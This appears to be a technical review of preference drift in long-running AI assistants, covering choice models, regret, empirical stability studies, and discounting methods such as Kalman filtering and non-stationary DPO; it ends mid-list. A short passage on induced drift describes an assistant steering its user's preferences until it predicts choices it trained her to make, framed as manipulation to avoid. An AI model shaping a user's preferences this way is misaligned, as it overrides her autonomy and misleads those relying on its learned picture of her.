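# Learning human preferences that drift over a long period of assistance

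## What it means for preferences to drift during assistance

An AI assistant that works for one person over a long period has to learn what that person wants, mainly from how they reacted to its earlier work. Preference drift is a lasting change in what someone wants, and it makes old evidence misleading. An assistant with a perfect record of last year's requests can serve the person badly today because it relies on that record. Research on the problem draws on online learning (the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions made one after another) and the psychology of choice. The research also draws on moral philosophy when the assistant's own behaviour affects what the person wants.

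An assistant might draft messages for the same person for years. At first she wants drafts of two or three lines that she can send after a glance. Later she wants full drafts, with the background and reasons written out, but she never tells the assistant that her preference has changed.

### Tasks, preference states and feedback

Each message is a task, numbered from t = 1 to T. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) sets up almost exactly this situation. In each round the assistant receives a context (the request, plus information such as the calendar), writes a draft, and gets back the version the person edited. The round is scored by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two versions, and the assistant's goal is a low total over all T rounds. There is no separate training phase, because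 every ordinary use of the assistant produces feedback. In the experiments T was 200, and GPT-4 simulated the person, editing according to written preferences that the assistant did not have access to.

The preference state, θ_t, is whatever determines how the person evaluates the assistant's actions at task t. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the same symbol for a person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as tastes. The assistant cannot observe θ_t and has only the history of requests, drafts and reactions. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models keep up with a simulated user over six months. In its formal model, the value of a reply depends on the history only through the user's current state, so old feedback is useful only as evidence about that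 state.

Users give feedback by choosing between drafts, correcting a draft or rating it, and these forms are not interchangeable. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a review of how preferences form and change, cites experiments in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether the experimenter asked them to choose, rate or name a price. If an assistant switched from offering pairs of drafts to asking for star ratings, it might therefore see an apparent shift in preferences that was caused only by the change in format.

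To get from choices back to a preference state, the assistant needs an account of how the state produces the choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every draft a value v, and the chance that the person picks draft A over draft B is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(A) − v(B))))

When the two values are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. So the model predicts noisy choices even when a preference is fixed. Someone who prefers short drafts by a constant margin of 2 will still pick the long one about 12 times in 100.

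*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studies how people choose between hypothetical kidney patients and models the value of each option using its features. Each feature has a weight, and the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is the weighted sum of the differences between their features. For message drafts, one feature would be length, and the shift from preferring short drafts to preferring full ones would be a change in its weight from negative to positive.

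*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the model, both of which fail in practice: only differences in value matter, and preferences are transitive (a person who prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C). The model also doesn't account for when a comparison was made. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adds this by letting value depend on time, with the ordinary model as the special case in which old and new comparisons count equally.

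### What goes wrong with a fixed preference

Most methods ignore when a preference was expressed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat assistants, has people compare pairs of outputs and then trains the system to produce the kind they pick. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a central premise of the method is that people can give stable judgments on the spot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, traces this omission to an earlier framework in which the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. *SPRInG* (2026) describes a similar practice in personalisation, where developers train a small add-on to the model on one snapshot of a user's history and then freeze it. Treating preferences as fixed is attractive because, if a preference never changes, all feedback bears on the same quantity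 and more of it always helps.

Suppose the person wants short drafts for 100 tasks and full ones from then on, and the assistant counts all past feedback equally. Fifty tasks after the change, the feedback still favors short drafts by 100 to 50, so the assistant keeps writing them. The counts are equal only at task 200, so the assistant takes about 100 tasks to switch. The delay is about as long as the period before the change, so after 1,000 tasks of short drafts, the assistant would take about 1,000 more to switch.

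Noise in the person's choices hardly changes this. If they pick the kind of draft they prefer 88% of the time, both before and after the change, the two margins shrink by the same proportion, and the estimate still switches to full drafts about 100 tasks after the change on average. Before it switches, though, the estimate can be wrong about both periods. The true difference in value is 2 in favour of short drafts before the change and 2 in favour of full drafts after it, but a Bradley–Terry fit to all the choices up to task 150 gives roughly 0.5 in favour of short, a mild preference that the person never held.

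The classical yardstick for a learner of this kind does not register the problem. Static regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single fixed choice in hindsight:

Static regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − min over u of Σ ℓ_t(u)

Here x_t is what the learner did at task t, ℓ_t is the loss at that task, and u is one choice kept for all T tasks. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces the idea with a guessing game. Each round, the player guesses a number between 0 and 1, then sees the true number and incurs a loss equal to the squared difference. A player who always guesses the average of the numbers so far has a static regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever the numbers are, so the bound per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

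Let 0 stand for a short draft and 1 for a full one, and suppose the person wants one kind for the first 100 rounds and the other for the next 100. The bound allows a regret of about 25, and the averaging player's regret is only about 0.6. But its total loss is 50.6, while a player who switched at round 101 would lose nothing. The regret is small because it is measured against the best fixed choice, a medium-length draft every time, which itself loses 50 and never gives the person what she wants.

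The theorem is sound, but it compares the learner with a single fixed choice, which is the wrong comparison when preferences drift. Orabona notes that a fixed choice may not be a good competitor for arbitrary sequences. In *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) call static regret inadequate for guiding the design of algorithms in changing environments. Theorists therefore also use dynamic, tracking and adaptive regret, which let the competitor change or measure regret over shorter periods.

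### Why an answer changes

An assistant that discarded its old evidence after one unexpected choice would also do badly, because the person's preference may not have changed. If someone has chosen short drafts 100 times and today picks the full one, there are at least seven possible explanations.

- She has learned what she already wanted. She always wanted readers to understand her, and has just noticed that full messages bring fewer follow-up questions. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe models of this case in which a true preference exists all along and the person does not know it at first. Her evaluation of drafts has changed for good, so this counts as drift, even though the underlying aim stayed put.
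- A life event has intervened. One simulated user of Li and colleagues likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks without ever saying so. A promotion could do the same to message length, and her latest explicit statement on the subject would then be out of date.
- Her taste has moved gradually, with no event to point to. *SPRInG* treats this as the normal case, whereas the model of Li and colleagues holds the state constant between life events. Both patterns seem likely to occur, perhaps in the same person for different preferences.
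- She has decided to change. People take up an art form in order to come to appreciate it, as Tan and colleagues point out, and she may have resolved to become someone who explains herself. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use the term meta-preferences for preferences about one's own preferences. Her habits may lag behind the decision for a while.
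- The assistant has influenced her. Perhaps it began to offer full drafts by default, she sent them because that was easiest, and she got used to them. Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour often comes before a preference and produces it. Kanwal and Tran add that the act of choosing can raise the value of the chosen option, mostly when the initial preference was weak. Drift that would not have happened, or would have gone differently, without the assistant is induced drift.
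- The context is different. The simulated user of Gao and colleagues wants an informal email to a friend and a professional greeting and closing in a report to a superior. If the person has always wanted full messages for clients and now has more clients, her average answer moves while her preference stays where it was. Passing bodily states can matter too: Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they weigh risks.
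- It was noise: a slip, a lapse of attention, a near-tie. Keswani and colleagues showed people the same pair of patients several times, and on average the answers changed about 6–20% of the time, more often on the harder pairs. Bradley–Terry predicts that last pattern, since small differences in value produce the least consistent choices.

### Why the cause matters

At first, all seven look the same to the assistant, which sees one full draft where a short one was expected, but the sensible responses are quite different.

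| Cause of the changed answer | Has the preference state changed? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what one already wanted | Yes, though the underlying aim has not | Help the person find out sooner, for instance by showing alternatives |
| Life event | Yes, often in several respects at once | Drop old feedback on the matters affected, and ask about the rest |
| Gradual drift | Yes, slowly | Let old feedback fade |
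| Deliberate choice | Yes, or it soon will | Follow the stated decision even while habits lag |
| The assistant's influence | Yes | Examine the influence before adapting to its result |
| Different context | No | Keep separate preferences for separate circumstances |
| Noise | No | Change nothing |

If the assistant mistakes a run of client messages for drift, it will start sending long drafts to colleagues who still want three lines. It can also dismiss real drift as noise and keep following a preference the person no longer has. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tracks users' interests in records of their online activity, recommends treating a brief burst of interest as an episode unless later behaviour supports it, and giving less weight to an old interest once the signal for it fades.

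People seem to want assistants to draw such distinctions. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each of 500 dialogues in five languages, choosing between replies that used different strategies. Where the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, annotators chose a reply that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. Where the evidence had become ambiguous, they did so only 8.5% of the time, and chose asking for information, checking the old preference and hedging between options over a quarter of the time each. Where newer evidence had overturned the old preference, they chose outright updating 26.2% of the time, only slightly more often than checking (24.6%). The dialogues were written for the study, so this is weaker evidence about what people want when their own messages are involved,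 though a drop as large as the one from 90.4% to 8.5% would probably still appear.

Finding the cause is harder than responding to it. In the kidney study, many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case an assistant should trust their earlier, more careful answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices. They regard this as a basic limit of learning from choices alone, because the assistant also needs to know people's reasons.

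The same limit appears in the mathematics. Tan and colleagues describe Boltzmann rationality, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra parameter, β, for how consistently a person chooses. It ranges from zero, where choices are random, to infinity, where they are perfectly consistent. When a person chooses between two drafts, the probability of each choice depends only on β multiplied by the difference in the drafts' value to that person. Distraction lowers β and a weakening preference shrinks the difference, so both can lead to exactly the same choices, and no number of choices between those two drafts will show which one occurred.

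An assistant that serves someone for years has three problems that build on one another. First, it has to keep up with changes in the person's preferences, discarding old feedback fast enough to catch up but slowly enough that a few odd answers don't mislead it. Second, it has to distinguish a lasting shift from noise or a new context while it has only a few answers. Third, it has to avoid changing the person's preferences in ways it shouldn't. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the person's next preference state depends on the assistant's last action, so the assistant partly steers what it is trying to learn. It could predict the person's choices perfectly because it had trained her to make them. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, but drawing those lines for a real assistant requires deciding whether the person's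 earlier or later preferences should count.

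## How much people's preferences change over weeks and months

How quickly an assistant should discard old feedback depends on how often preferences really change. Measuring this requires asking the same people the same questions more than once, and few studies have done so. Most of them asked about moral judgments, at intervals of days or weeks. The exception is a dataset that Li and colleagues collected to make the simulated users in *HorizonBench* realistic. It covers everyday preferences such as food, daily routine and work style.

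### Everyday preferences before and after an event

Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. In each survey they rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale from strong dislike (or no importance) to strong liking (or great importance). The items ranged from concrete ones, such as spicy food, crowded places and hard exercise, to broader ones, such as competition, recognition and following social norms.

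Participants also described something new that they planned to do before the next survey. They named six of their own preferences that this event could change, and gave each one a rating. In the following survey they rated the same six again and said whether the plan had gone ahead. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings and 960 reports on planned events.

Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, which is the distance from neutral to either end of the scale. (They stopped at five because a life event in *HorizonBench* changes two to five preferences at once.) Of the 470 events that had happened or were underway and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The result depends heavily on how large a move has to be before it counts:

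| Smallest move that counts | Events with two to five such moves | Average number of ratings that moved | Average size of those moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 points |

The last column mostly follows from the first, since an average of only those moves of three points or more must be at least three. It is therefore weak evidence of how far a typical preference moves after an event. The right threshold also depends on how the assistant uses the preference. If someone only mildly prefers short drafts, a shift of two points could be enough to make her want full ones. With a two-point threshold, nearly half of the events count as having changed a preference.

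The 17.5% figure probably overstates how much preferences drift in general, because participants chose the six preferences they expected the event to affect. The estimate also compares ratings only two weeks apart, which is too short to show that a change lasted. Participants kept rating the preferences tied to earlier events, so the data could be used to measure how many changes persisted, but the published estimate doesn't use those later ratings.

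The participants were also unusual. Nearly all were under 40, 87.5% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who rate things for a living may use a seven-point scale more consistently or more mechanically than others do. The participants rated their own tastes, and nobody checked whether people who lowered their rating for crowded places also went to fewer of them.

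At every survey except the last, participants also predicted how they would rate the 52 items at each later survey. Economists hypothesize that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones, a tendency called projection bias. If they are right, the predicted ratings should change less over the 13 weeks than the actual ones. The result would matter for an assistant that asks its user whether a new preference will last. Li and colleagues describe this test but report no result.

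### How much of the 17.5% could be noise

People asked to rate the same thing twice often give two different numbers, even if nothing has happened in between. Suppose that events have no effect at all, and that each of the six ratings moves by three points or more with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that two to five of them do so is

1 − (1 − q)^6 − 6q(1 − q)^5 − q^6

If 5% of ratings moved far enough to count as a change in two weeks for no lasting reason, this noise alone would make about 3% of events seem to have changed the person's preferences. The figure would be 11% if 10% of ratings moved this way, and 22% if 15% did. Noise alone would produce the observed 17.5% if about 13% of ratings did.

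We don't know whether q is that high for everyday preferences, but a comparable measurement exists for moral judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The rating changed in 49% of cases, by 1.93 points on average. In 14% of cases it crossed the neutral point, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and these changes averaged 3.56 points.

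The paper doesn't report how many ratings moved by three points or more. But a rating that stays on one side of neutral can move by at most two points, so all of these larger moves must have reached or crossed neutral. Together with the averages, this suggests that roughly 10–15% of ratings moved that far. For that range, the formula gives between 11% and 22% of events, so noise of this size could account for all of the 17.5%.

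It may well be smaller for everyday preferences. Sacrificial dilemmas are hard by design, and people presumably know better whether they like spicy food than whether to push a stranger off a bridge. One detail also fits real change somewhat better than independent noise. At a q of 13%, the events that met the definition would average 2.2 large moves. They actually averaged 2.61, so large moves clustered more than chance would predict. An event that affects several related preferences would produce this clustering, but so would a minority of participants who rate erratically, or a bad mood on the day of the survey.

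Li and colleagues give no comparison without an event, so the share of the 17.5% that events caused could be anywhere from most of it to none. They leave cancelled and delayed events out of their estimate, but participants' ratings around those would show how often two to five preferences change when the planned event hasn't taken place. The 52 recurring items could serve as a second baseline.

### Whether changed judgments last

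Earlier research on repeated moral judgments mostly reports correlations, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. In the studies that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collect, the correlation was 0.44 for an interview that measures moral reasoning and 0.72 for a short written test of it. For the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general moral principles, one team found correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 across its five scales, and another found 0.46 to 0.75. For Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's own dilemmas, the correlation was 0.66, the same as in the one earlier study of such dilemmas. So judgments about dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable compared with other moral judgments.

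A correlation doesn't show whether a person who changed an answer had changed their mind, so the researchers brought 241 of the participants back for a third round after another week. When a rating had crossed the neutral point between the first two rounds, the odds that it would cross again between the second and third were about five times as high as when it had not. Someone who has thought a dilemma through and reached a new view should keep to it. Only 16.2% of participants said that they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for about 17% of the ratings that changed between the first two rounds. Most of the changes therefore look like noise around a judgment that was never firm.

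### Repeated choices between kidney patients

An assistant often learns from choices rather than ratings, and the best data on repeated choices come from the kidney allocation studies. In the first, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two hypothetical patients 60 times in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the pairs in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the larger of two experiments, which had usable data from 52 participants, people repeated their usual choice more than 99% of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time on three contested pairs. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

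On each contested pair, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair), so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. They also changed their answers more when the model fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores, as one would expect of close calls. By the same logic, a person who barely cares how long her messages are will seem to an assistant to keep changing her mind, even if her indifference is stable.

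Keswani and colleagues repeated the design with more people. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. Sessions were about 45 hours apart, and participants who completed all five took a little over eight days. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In two of these pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other four pairs were more evenly balanced.

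The first measure is response stability, the share of presentations of a pair on which the person made their more frequent choice. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. Average response stability was between 0.80 and 0.94, which gives the figure of 6–20% changed answers. This measure ignores the order of the answers, so someone who switched permanently from A to B after five of ten presentations scores 0.5, as does someone who alternated throughout. The 6–20% therefore mixes drift and noise in unknown proportions.

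The second measure, model stability, asks whether the person's way of deciding has changed. The researchers fitted a separate model to the 60 choices from each session, let the models for two sessions predict the choice for 10,000 random pairs of patients, and counted how often the predictions agreed. They then corrected for agreement by chance:

Model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

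If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6.

Two models of the same person can make different predictions even when the person hasn't changed, because 60 choices are too few to determine anyone's rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this error with a simulated participant who applied one fixed rule without mistakes. Models fitted to its separate sessions agreed on only 88–90% of pairs. For real participants, agreement was between 80% and 85% depending on the experiment and the type of model, or about 5 to 9 percentage points lower. This gap need not come from changed preferences, because a real person with a fixed rule and some noise in their answers would also score lower than the simulated participant.

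Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between sessions fell as the gap between them grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). This is better evidence of drift, because with noise and fitting error alone, sessions a week apart should agree as well as sessions on neighbouring days. Some people's rules seem to have changed within days, but fatigue or growing boredom with the task could produce the same pattern.

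### Four kinds of participant and how well a model predicts them

Keswani and colleagues divided the 404 people at the median of each measure, which gave four groups. Half the sample therefore counts as unstable on each measure, however steady people were overall.

| Group | People | How they decided over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on |
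| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed down in the same way |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Weighed many features throughout |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Spread their choices over the most features and kept changing their weights |

The two measures mostly go together (their correlation is 0.65), so the second and third groups are small. The researchers report that changes in the weights grew strongly from session to session in the last group, but they measured this with a running total, which could not have fallen for anyone. The comparison between groups is more informative, and it shows that the 153 people in the last group had the largest shifts.

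People with less stable preferences were harder to predict. The researchers trained a neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model for each person on 80% of that person's choices and tested it on the rest. These personal models made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 per 100 for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 did worse than the personal models in every group, though by the smallest margin for the least stable people.

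The gap of 0.16 doesn't show that preferences drifted, because someone who answers erratically is hard to predict even if their preferences stay the same. So the researchers also trained models on single sessions and tracked each model's errors through the later sessions. In the least stable group, errors increased with the number of choices since training for models trained on session one, three or four, but the trend was not statistically significant for session two. Erratic answers alone should not make errors increase over time, so this result, like the fall in agreement over time, suggests some lasting change in preferences.

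It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to people who use an assistant. The participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients, with no consequences and no feedback. Someone who uses an assistant faces the consequences of its drafts, which may make her answers more careful and stable. Those consequences also give her reasons to change her mind, and she has years to do so, whereas the kidney studies lasted two weeks at most. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

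### Answers with no preference behind them

Some answers may have no preference behind them, although we have assumed so far that they all do, even if they reflect it badly. Survey researchers have suspected this since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

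Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same happens when people rate the output of AI systems. They searched PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot replies, for cases where one person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44, with an average difference of 35 points, and sorted them into four categories:

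- In 25 cases they saw a non-attitude, meaning that the person had no preference to report. One annotator scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They judged 14 to be constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.
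- Four were measurement artifacts, in which the person probably misread the reply or misunderstood the task. In one, the chatbot had merely repeated the prompt and still received 47 on one of two occasions.
- Only one case seemed to involve a genuine preference, and an unsettled one. It concerned a reply that agreed with a political statement, scored at 63 and 85.

The figure of one genuine rating in 44 doesn't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores conflicted and excluded people who scored a reply the same way twice. Sorting the cases also required judgment. One question was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and the researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. The scheme also had no category for someone who held one view, changed it for good, and reported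 both accurately, so any real drift among the 44 cases would have been classified as something else.

Even so, the study is closer to an assistant's situation than the kidney experiments are, because its participants rated actual chatbot replies. Much of what an assistant asks its user to rate is as routine as a greeting, and if the user has no opinion about it, their scores will vary widely even when their preferences haven't changed.

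Ghafouri and colleagues also found that such inconsistency doesn't always average out. In PluriHarms, a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. When two requests said the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. These are differences between people, so they don't show that one person's careless answers lean in a particular direction. If a person's careless answers do lean one way, an assistant that averages all of her ratings will settle on the wrong value even when her preference doesn't change.

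## Giving recent evidence more weight

An assistant that counts every past answer equally takes about as long to notice a change as the old preference lasted. The usual remedy is to give answers less weight as they age. The assistant then reacts within a set number of tasks, however long the person held the old preference. But it bases its estimate on fewer answers, so it makes more mistakes while the preference is stable.

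### Sliding windows and discounting

A sliding window keeps only the last W answers. Suppose the person chooses between a short and a full draft at every task, and the assistant follows the majority of her last W choices. If her preference switches from one to the other and she always picks what she prefers, the new choices become the majority after about W/2 tasks.

How many mistakes a short window causes depends on how firm the preference is. If the two kinds of draft differ in value by 2, she picks the better one 88% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and even a window of five gives the wrong majority only 1.4% of the time. If they differ by 0.5, she picks the better one only 62% of the time, and short windows do much worse:

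| Window | Tasks until the majority switches after a complete change | Chance of a wrong majority when a weak preference is steady |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 28% |
| 21 | 11 | 12% |
| 101 | 51 | 0.6% |

The last column somewhat overstates the harm, because someone with a weak preference loses little when she gets the other kind of draft.

Exponential discounting fades old answers gradually. An answer that is k tasks old has weight γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The assistant doesn't need to store the history, because it can update a running average after each answer:

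new estimate = old estimate + (1 − γ) × (latest answer − old estimate)

Over a long history the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which measures the length of the learner's memory. With γ = 0.9 the memory is 10 tasks. An answer from seven tasks ago counts a little under half as much as the latest one, and an answer from 50 tasks ago counts about 0.5% as much.

### The Kalman filter

Neither method tells the assistant which W or γ to use. The Kalman filter, a standard form of Bayesian filtering, derives the right amount of forgetting from two assumptions: how fast the preference moves and how noisy the answers are. Let θ_t be how much more the person values a full draft than a short one at task t, and let y_t be a numerical rating of that difference. The filter assumes that

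θ_t = θ_(t−1) + a random step with mean 0 and variance q

y_t = θ_t + a random error with mean 0 and variance r

and that both the steps and the errors follow a normal distribution. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* calls the first kind of variation volatility and the second stochasticity. The two have opposite effects: volatility is a reason to learn faster from a surprising answer, and stochasticity a reason to learn more slowly.

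The assistant keeps an estimate m of the preference and a variance P that measures its uncertainty about that estimate. At each task, it goes through four steps.

1. Before the answer arrives, it allows for the possibility that the preference has moved. The estimate stays at m_(t−1), but the variance rises to P_(t−1) + q.
2. It computes the gain, which is the share of any surprise that it will attribute to the preference: K_t = (P_(t−1) + q) / (P_(t−1) + q + r).
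3. It moves the estimate by that share of the surprise: m_t = m_(t−1) + K_t (y_t − m_(t−1)).
4. It reduces the variance, because it has learned something: P_t = (1 − K_t)(P_(t−1) + q).

*Dynamic prefrontal coupling coordinates adaptive decision-making* uses the same equations for a task in which people choose repeatedly among three options.

If r = 1 and q = 0.01, and the assistant starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1, the first gain is 1.01/2.01, or about 0.50. A first rating of +2 moves the estimate to about 1, and the variance falls to about 0.50. The second gain is 0.34, the third 0.26 and the tenth 0.12. The gain levels off above zero because each task adds a little new uncertainty. With a fixed preference (q = 0), it would keep falling towards zero.

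To find the level, note that steps 2 and 4 together give P_t = r K_t. Once the gain has stopped changing, step 2 therefore becomes

K = (rK + q) / (rK + q + r)

Multiplying out leaves rK² + qK − q = 0. With s = q/r, the positive solution is

K = (−s + √(s² + 4s)) / 2

The drift and noise variances matter only through their ratio. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* explains that, in its own version of the model, the initial uncertainty determines the first learning rate, and the ratio of drift variance to noise variance determines the learning rate the learner settles on. Once the learning rate has settled, the filter is identical to exponential discounting with γ = 1 − K.

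With noise variance r = 1 and drift variance q = 0.01, the steady gain is about 0.095, a memory of roughly 10 tasks. With q = 0.0001 it is about 0.01, or roughly 100 tasks. The memory grows only tenfold when the drift variance falls a hundredfold because averaging n answers reduces the noise variance to r/n, while the preference drifts over those n tasks with a variance of about nq. The two are equal when n = √(r/q). This helps an assistant that must estimate q from the person's answers, since an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four changes the memory by only a factor of two.

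The next table shows how a memory of the wrong length affects the estimate. It gives the expected squared error for three fixed gains, split into the parts caused by noise and by drift. An assistant that used each new answer as its estimate would have an error of 1.

| Gain (memory) | Error from noise | Error from drift if q = 0.01 | Error from drift if q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (2 tasks) | 0.333 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
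| 0.095 (about 10 tasks) | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 (100 tasks) | 0.005 | 0.493 | 0.005 |

If the preference drifts quickly, an assistant with a memory of 100 tasks has a total error of about 0.50, compared with 0.095 for the best memory length. Nearly all of that error comes from acting on an outdated preference. If the preference drifts slowly, a memory of 10 tasks is too short and raises the error from 0.01 to 0.05, nearly all of it from noise. Even the best memory length leaves some error, because the preference keeps changing while the assistant learns it.

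The filter is optimal only if preferences move in small random steps. A promotion that reverses someone's taste overnight breaks that assumption. After a sudden jump, a filter with a gain of 0.095 covers half the distance in about 7 tasks and 90% in about 23. With a gain of 0.01, it needs about 70 and 230 tasks. Surprising answers don't speed it up, because the gain depends only on q, r and the number of answers so far.

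### Non-stationary direct preference optimization

Developers can discount old evidence when they train language models, even though the models don't store a preference as one number. *Right Now, Wrong Then* introduced the best-known way to do this in 2024. The method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on records of a prompt x, a reply a that someone preferred and a reply a′ that they rejected.

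Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually fits a separate reward model to such comparisons, then trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty, scaled by a constant τ, for moving away from a reference model. DPO skips the reward model. It relies on the fact that the best possible model π for that objective satisfies

r(x, a) = τ log [π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] + a term that depends only on x

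where π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives reply a to prompt x, and π_ref(a|x) is the same for the reference model. The model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every reply. Let h be the implied reward of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one, so that the term in x cancels. DPO minimises −Σ log σ(h_i) over all comparisons i, where σ is the logistic function. This amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model in which every comparison counts equally.

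The non-stationary version lets the reward depend on time:

P(a over a′ at time t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t))

It then trains the model for the present time T by giving less weight to old comparisons:

Loss = −Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) log σ(h_i)

Here t_i is the time step at which the person made comparison i. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the latest step has full weight, and one from 50 steps earlier has about 8% of that weight. The penalty for moving away from the reference model can't replace the discount. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that such a penalty limits how far the model moves but does not correct an outdated reward.

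The paper also gives a theoretical guarantee. It assumes that the total variation of the preference up to time T is at most a known amount B_T, and that the model's preferences are linear in d features. The comparisons must cover the relevant replies well enough, and every time step must contribute a similar number of them, so that the total number n grows in proportion to T. If

γ = 1 − (B_T / (dT))^(1/2)

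then, according to the theorem, the regret is

Õ(d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4))

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Regret here means the gap in expected reward at time T between the best model and the trained one, and not a sum over all tasks. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much at the usual rate for preferences that don't change.

The theorem can't hold for every kind of drift its assumptions allow. Suppose the person reverses her preference at time T, just after the last comparison. The data contain no trace of the change, so no method could serve her well at that moment. Yet the total variation is fixed, so the stated bound shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof wrongly divides the effect of each change by T, however recent the change is. That step is reasonable if the drift is spread evenly over the whole record. Even then, the bound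 shrinks only if B_T grows more slowly than the square root of n, which excludes someone whose tastes keep changing at a steady pace.

The experiments are more informative than the bound. In the simplest one, a simulated preference stayed fixed for 33 time steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed until step 100. Each step had 20 comparisons, and testing took place at step 101. Ordinary DPO did worst. The discounted version kept its accuracy above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but those values correspond to memories of 2 to 33 steps, which all fit within the final stable period. The choice of γ would probably matter more for a preference that was still changing. A sliding window of 33 steps eventually matched the discounted version but needed more training, and longer windows did worse because they included conflicting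 data.

The other experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model from Meta, and measured how often the tuned model's implied reward was higher for the currently preferred reply in a pair.

- For gradual drift, the researchers took survey answers about global issues and moved them over 100 steps from the typical answers of people in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method reached more than 60% accuracy, against about 55% for methods that ignore time. Simply writing the time step into the prompt didn't help much.
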